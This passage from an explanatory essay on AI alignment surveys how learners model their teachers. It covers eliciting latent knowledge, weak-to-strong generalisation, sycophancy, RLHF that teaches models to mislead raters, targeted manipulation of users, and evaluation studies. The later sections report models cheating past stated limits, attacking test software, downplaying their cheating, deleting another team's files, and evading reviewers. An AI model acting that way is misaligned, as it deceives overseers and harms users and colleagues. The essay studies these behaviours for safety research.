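With the harness, the models do about as well as they do alone, whichever adviser they have, and the formula suggests why. In a task with a single decision, the estimate of the adviser starts at 0.5, and a favourable rating v raises it to 0.5 + v²/4. For the estimate to pass a success rate of 71%, v has to be above 0.9, but the average rating for helpful advice was only 0.54. The harness therefore protects the model in these tasks mostly by making it ignore its adviser. A less cautious setting would let through more good advice, but also more bad advice.

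In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found a similar gap with statistics. They showed six models a group chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source gave an impossibly precise result. For a share of 75% among 2,400 customers, a 95% confidence interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, but this one was 0.06 points wide. When the models reviewed that claim alone, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But when they combined the four sources into one estimate, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones, averaged over three subjects.

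In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the source significant weight. Telling the models exactly which errors to check for didn't solve the problem, because the models that then trusted the impossible figures less also trusted valid figures less. Ignorance explains some of the results, since most models missed a subtler flaw in a marketing claim even when they saw the claim alone. But ignorance can't explain the result for the customer figures, which every model could check.

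### Choosing what to teach

A pedagogical learner has to predict what a teacher would choose to show. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make that choice. A simulated student moves through a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the links. The model sees the whole network and the student's route, and can reveal one link.

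In one example the student earns 4 points and finishes at a point worth 1, although a link from the previous point leads to one worth 3. A student who knew about that link would have used it, so a teacher can infer that she doesn't know it. Revealing it raises her score to 6. The ideal teacher scores each link x by

U(x) = Σ P(K | route) × [V(K with x) − V(K)]

K is a set of links the student might know, and V is the best score she can get with those links. A simpler teacher could skip the inference and reveal the link that joins the highest rewards. Both rules pick the same link in this example, so the test also needs networks where they pick different ones.

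Harootonian and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ideal teacher's formula best described most models' choices. People were split between good teachers, who seemed to infer what the student knew, and weaker ones, who used shortcuts. Harootonian and colleagues warn that a model could make the same choices using a sophisticated shortcut, without representing the student's knowledge.

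A second experiment gives that warning some support. People taught better when they were asked to mark three links that the student probably didn't know, and the improvement lasted after the marking stopped. The language models also marked sensible links, but as with the bad advice, their useful judgements didn't reliably lead to better decisions, and their teaching sometimes got worse.

### From the prompt to the training data

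A model that can judge a source's reliability in a prompt won't necessarily apply that judgement when it is trained on the source. When the model reads a prompt, its parameters stay fixed, and it can reason about the speaker before it answers. A training step on the same text updates the parameters without that reasoning. A model might therefore recognise an advert as biased when asked, but still absorb its claims if a developer trains it on the advert.

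In the experiment with random tags, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the prompt next to the questions, the model used them to answer, but the researchers found no implicit meta-learning. The model that learned more from definitions with the reliable tag relied on a meaningless string and that string's record, so its success doesn't show that it could have judged a stranger who earns a commission.

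A direct test would use speakers with no track record. Researchers could invent claims about products and attribute each one to a speaker whose motives are stated, such as a paid promoter or a customer with nothing to gain. They would ask the model how much it trusts each speaker, then fine-tune a copy on the claims and measure which ones it repeats as fact. Swapping the speakers between claims would rule out differences in how believable the claims are. Replacing the speaker descriptions with random strings would show how much of the effect comes from grouping the claims by speaker alone. Researchers could also test whether knowing a speaker's motives changes how many repetitions the model needs before it accepts a claim.

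## When the learner predicts the teacher's judgement instead of the goal

A wrong model of the teacher can mislead a learner, but even a perfect model can be unsafe. It lets the learner predict the teacher's mistakes, and ordinary training rewards the learner for repeating them.

Suppose people watch 1,000 videos of a warehouse robot and label each one according to whether the robot damaged a parcel. They get 950 right. In the other 50, the robot turns the damaged side away from the camera, so they label the parcel undamaged. The learner also receives readings from the robot's grip, so it could work out what really happened. If it reports that, it matches 950 of the labels and scores 95%. It would score 100% by predicting the labels, including the wrong ones. Training for a higher score therefore pushes it towards predicting what the labellers will say instead of reporting what happened.

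This happens only because the errors are predictable. If the labellers had made errors at random, no learner could predict them, and both strategies would score about 95% on new labels.

More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. Even if the truthful learner allows for a 5% chance of error in every label, it needs about 286 more bits than the label predictor to encode the 1,000 labels. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A preference for simple explanations could favour the truthful learner if that learner were at least 286 bits simpler than the label predictor. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, it would have to be 2,864 bits simpler.

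A learner could avoid this by modelling the labellers' false beliefs separately, as Lang and Forré propose, but somebody has to tell it what those beliefs are.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already made a similar argument about goals. If a machine looks for the most accurate model of a person's behaviour, it ends up with a perfect copy of her, which can do no better than she does. To do better, it needs a model of her mistakes so it can avoid copying them. Christiano thinks a simple error model can be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

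### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each plan it might carry out. People judge the predicted videos, and the system chooses a plan whose video they would like. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond but leaves a picture of it in front of the camera would look excellent to them.

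To predict that video, the system must in some sense have worked out that the picture is there. The designers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to read the system's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" For this training, the designers can supply correct answers only for situations that people understand.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, but if the labels contain predictable mistakes, the simulator fits them better. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no mistakes, because even then the translator fits the data no better than the simulator.

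Better labels are only a limited help. The designers could ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the result, since she knows what she did. But a reporter could still pass by simulating a person who thinks of every trick a human could. AI assistants could also teach people more about the vault, but the system might have learned things that people would take far too long to discover through ordinary science.

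Another option is to penalise complexity or computing time, to favour the honest translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while the translator only has to link human concepts to the system's own. But a penalty on complexity may stop favouring the translator as the system's picture of the world grows, because the translation may keep getting longer while the model of the person stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time, because the translator can reuse work the system has already done.

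"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a method if it can describe any possible case in which the method fails, however unlikely. Its counterexamples therefore show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that a real system would learn the human simulator.

### Making the honest answer pay for itself

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had sketched a way to remove the label predictor's advantage in simplicity. Suppose the system's model of the world takes N bits to describe. The model already contains people, so specifying "whatever the person will say" might take only 1,000 more bits, while specifying how to translate the model into language might take 10,000. Predicting the person would then be 9,000 bits simpler, so a preference for simplicity would favour it.

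Christiano proposes learning both ways of answering together, which takes 11,000 bits, not counting the description of how the people in the model use language. The designer then requires the two to agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly. Hardly any of the possible descriptions of people would pass that test. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ does, the requirement determines 10,000 bits of the description, which then don't have to be specified separately. The total is N + 11,000 − 10,000, or N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the label predictor alone.

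To break the tie, the designer adds questions that people usually get wrong, with answers from a more careful process that uses extra cameras, more people and help from AI. Predicting the ordinary labeller then no longer fits the data. The learner could still fit it by predicting the careful process, but if that takes 2,000 bits, answering honestly is favoured because it takes 1,000 fewer.

Christiano made these figures up to illustrate the argument, and he called the assumptions behind them somewhat heroic. They include that the careful process is harder to predict than an ordinary labeller, and that a random description of people is no more likely to use language correctly than a random translator. The careful labels also have to be extremely good. If one in a thousand is predictably wrong, the honest answer needs about 1,140 extra bits to encode 100,000 labels, which is more than its lead.

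### Letting people judge the hypotheses

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* proposes that the machine search for an explanation people can read, and that people judge how plausible it is. Suppose a set of labelled dog photos shows huskies only on snow. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky", a rule a person would find absurd. It might then fail on huskies standing on grass.

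The machine therefore looks for written instructions z that maximise

log P_human(z) + Σ log P_human(y | x, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The second measures how likely people would consider each known label y for its photo x if they accepted the instructions. If "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labels as well as the rule about white pixels, and people find it 1,000 times as plausible, the odds are 1,000 to one in its favour. People can't assess every candidate, so the machine learns to imitate their judgements and uses the imitation in its search. People then use the winning instructions to label new photos, and a final model learns from those labels.

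This could also help with the parcel videos. If the instructions included "labellers miss damage on the side facing away from the camera", they would account for all 1,000 labels, and a person reading them could tell which facts were about the labellers and which were about the parcels.

The method assumes that everything the machine has learned can be written as instructions people understand. That may be true for dog breeds, but it is doubtful for protein folding. One alternative is to search for a neural network together with written notes on what each part detects. But the notes could be wrong. The label "husky detector" on a snow detector could fit the training photos, and people would have to notice that the detector doesn't respond to ears or tails.

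Christiano and colleagues' deeper objection is that the hypothesis that best predicts the vault's camera footage might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond. People who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still not know how to answer the question they care about.

### Feedback that stays open to reinterpretation

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, assumes that all feedback is open to question. Children learn a language from speech that contains mistakes and from rules that have exceptions, yet they learn to recognise the mistakes. Demski wants a machine that can similarly revise its interpretation of earlier feedback.

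Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a rater approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Her approval raises the probability of the answer being right from 50% to 90%. She later explains that she was rating only its tone. A machine that kept the original approval can reinterpret it and go back to 50%, which it couldn't do if it had treated the approval as a fixed reward.

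Her explanation and the machine's rule for interpreting explanations might also be mistaken. John Wentworth suggested that the machine, like a pedagogical learner, assume from the start that people choose their feedback to communicate something. Demski objected that this builds in one model of communication that the machine might never be able to revise.

He would rather have one learner handle every level, so that what it learns about mistakes at one level carries over to the others. His trial design uses quantilisers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of a set of options thought to be safe, instead of always taking the top one. Other quantilisers choose the scoring rule, the safe options and the percentage. More layers choose the settings for those quantilisers, until another layer would change nothing.

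Demski himself found serious flaws in this design. It converts each piece of feedback into an update by a fixed rule, so the feedback isn't fully open to reinterpretation. A harmful initial component could also choose innocent-looking successors that serve its aims, then disappear before anyone could correct it. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, doubts that people can give good feedback at such abstract levels, where they often miss points that would be obvious in a concrete case. The proposal describes a useful property for a learner, but the design doesn't achieve it.

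### When the student knows more than the teacher

None of these arguments tells us how often trained models really copy their teachers' errors. To find out, researchers need a student that is more capable than its teacher and a set of answers that they can check. They can get both by training a strong language model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for the fallible human. If the strong model does better than its teacher, this is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual measure is

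share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. With the parcel videos, the teacher is 95% accurate and the ceiling is 100%. A student that copied every error would recover none of the gap, and a student that reported the truth would recover all of it.

In the best-known early study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap it recovered between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On standard language tasks it recovered about half, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, it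 recovered only about a tenth.

A strong model doesn't always become a label predictor. This is probably because it already represents the intended task, and can learn to use that representation more easily than it can learn the teacher's peculiar errors. Larger students copied fewer of those errors. However, Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing.

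Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) supported part of this explanation in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that students gained more from weak teachers whose mistakes differed from the students' own. They also found that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike, which could make one model less able to correct another.

A learner may also be able to use fewer human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues had a model find labels that were mutually consistent and easy to predict from one another, then trained it on those. On tests of truthfulness, maths checking and helpfulness, this worked about as well as training on the reference labels and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model, so it wouldn't reveal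 one person's unusual preferences.

In most of these tests, someone knew the right answers. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda still treats the matter as open for work that human raters can't check. Its questions include whether models learn better from raters who discuss their judgements first, or from labels weighted by the rater's confidence.

### Learning to please the rater

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that training on human approval teaches models to exploit raters' errors. All five AI assistants studied tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In the human judgements behind this kind of training, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written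 flattering answer to a correct one.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

Training on raters' judgements can also make those judgements less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its computer programs. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. The trained model wrote some programs that were harder to read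 and some that passed the raters' simple tests despite being wrong.

No one had told the model to mislead anyone. It also didn't need to understand the raters, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns approval, whether or not the model represents why it works. For example, a model could learn that long, confident answers score well without predicting what a particular person will think. These results are therefore limited evidence about human simulators.

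In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The simulated users were language models, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how often it would happen with real people.

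### Knowing what the teacher wants and doing something else

A model may infer exactly what people want and still not do it. Developers need to distinguish this from misunderstanding, because better inference would fix only the misunderstanding. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it investigates its models' misbehaviour, and notes that a model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway.

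Agents that cheat on their tasks provide some evidence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into a simulated computer system within stated limits. Every model AISI analysed sometimes tried to exceed those limits, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

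AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took the action. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. In these cases the model had evidently inferred enough about its testers' wishes to recognise that the action might be cheating. But models often cheated without any written reasoning about it, so we can't tell how typical these cases are.

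Other apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess". A chess program was available on the same computer, and the model used it in all 20 games. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", the model used the program in only 1 of 10 games and lost the other nine. He concludes that the model may have failed to infer an unstated rule rather than knowingly broken one.

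Hoang found that the model usually followed the rule once the wording made it clear. This doesn't show that the model had misunderstood the original request, since it might have guessed what the tester meant and used the loophole anyway. A researcher could test this by asking separate copies of the model that had no game to win whether the tester would want them to use the chess program. If the copies said no, better inference wouldn't have prevented the cheating. A commenter on Hoang's post pointed out that users also need the model to do what they intend the first time, without trying dozens of wordings.

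Clear rules don't always stop models from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the warning. Those eight models had been told the rules, so a failure to infer them can't explain the cheating.

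*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes models that flexibly pursue reward from models with reflexes that earlier rewards instilled. A reflex can persist even when the model has information that should make it pointless. A model with such a reflex might describe the user's wishes correctly and still take the shortcut, without deciding to disobey.

### What cheating rates measure

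The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

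All the models faced the same scenarios, so a gap this large is good evidence that they behave differently in those scenarios. Small gaps are much weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for example, and Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for that score. Very different patterns can also produce the same average. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of its runs in every scenario.

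The cheating rates don't measure how well a model understands people. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. It may not have realised that the team would mind, or it may have realised and deleted the files anyway, but the deletion counts as cheating in either case. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate could likewise come from better inference about what users want, a stronger tendency to act on what it infers, or training on similar tasks.

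A low rate also depends on what the test can detect. NIST, the US standards agency, says its counts of cheating show what its transcript-reading tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* similarly argues that good results on OpenAI's safety tests can't rule out that the earlier GPT-6 Astra only appears to be aligned.

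### The case for leaving people out

If predicting people makes it possible to fool them, perhaps some systems shouldn't model people at all. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers should put more effort into designs that don't model people. One of their main reasons is that human review works as an independent check on such systems.

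Suppose 10% of a system's plans are secretly harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of those and approves every good plan. If the system knows nothing about the reviewer, only about 1.1% of the approved plans are harmful. If it can predict her decisions perfectly, it can submit only plans she will approve, including harmful ones she won't catch. In the worst case, 10% of the approved plans are harmful, so her approval is no evidence that a plan is safe.

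Leaving people out would also weaken the label predictor. In Christiano's example, predicting what a person will say takes only 1,000 bits because the system's model of the world already contains people. Otherwise, the label predictor would have to learn about people from the labels alone, and answering honestly might be simpler.

One objection to avoiding human models is that most useful work involves people. A household robot that knows nothing about people can't tell that its owner would mind it driving over the rug, and no system can infer a person's goals from behaviour without some model of that person. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models would be difficult, partly because a system can pick up information about people from data that seem unrelated to them. A language model trained on human writing has little chance of not learning about people.

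Keeping a system ignorant of people would not prevent all the harm either, since the robot hand that hovered in front of the ball fooled its raters without knowing anything about them. A designer would also have to avoid training the system on the reviewer's verdicts to keep the review independent. That seems practical for a system that designs computer chips or proteins, where physical tests can supply the training signal and people can review the finished design. It is much harder for a general assistant, whose job is to work out what people want.
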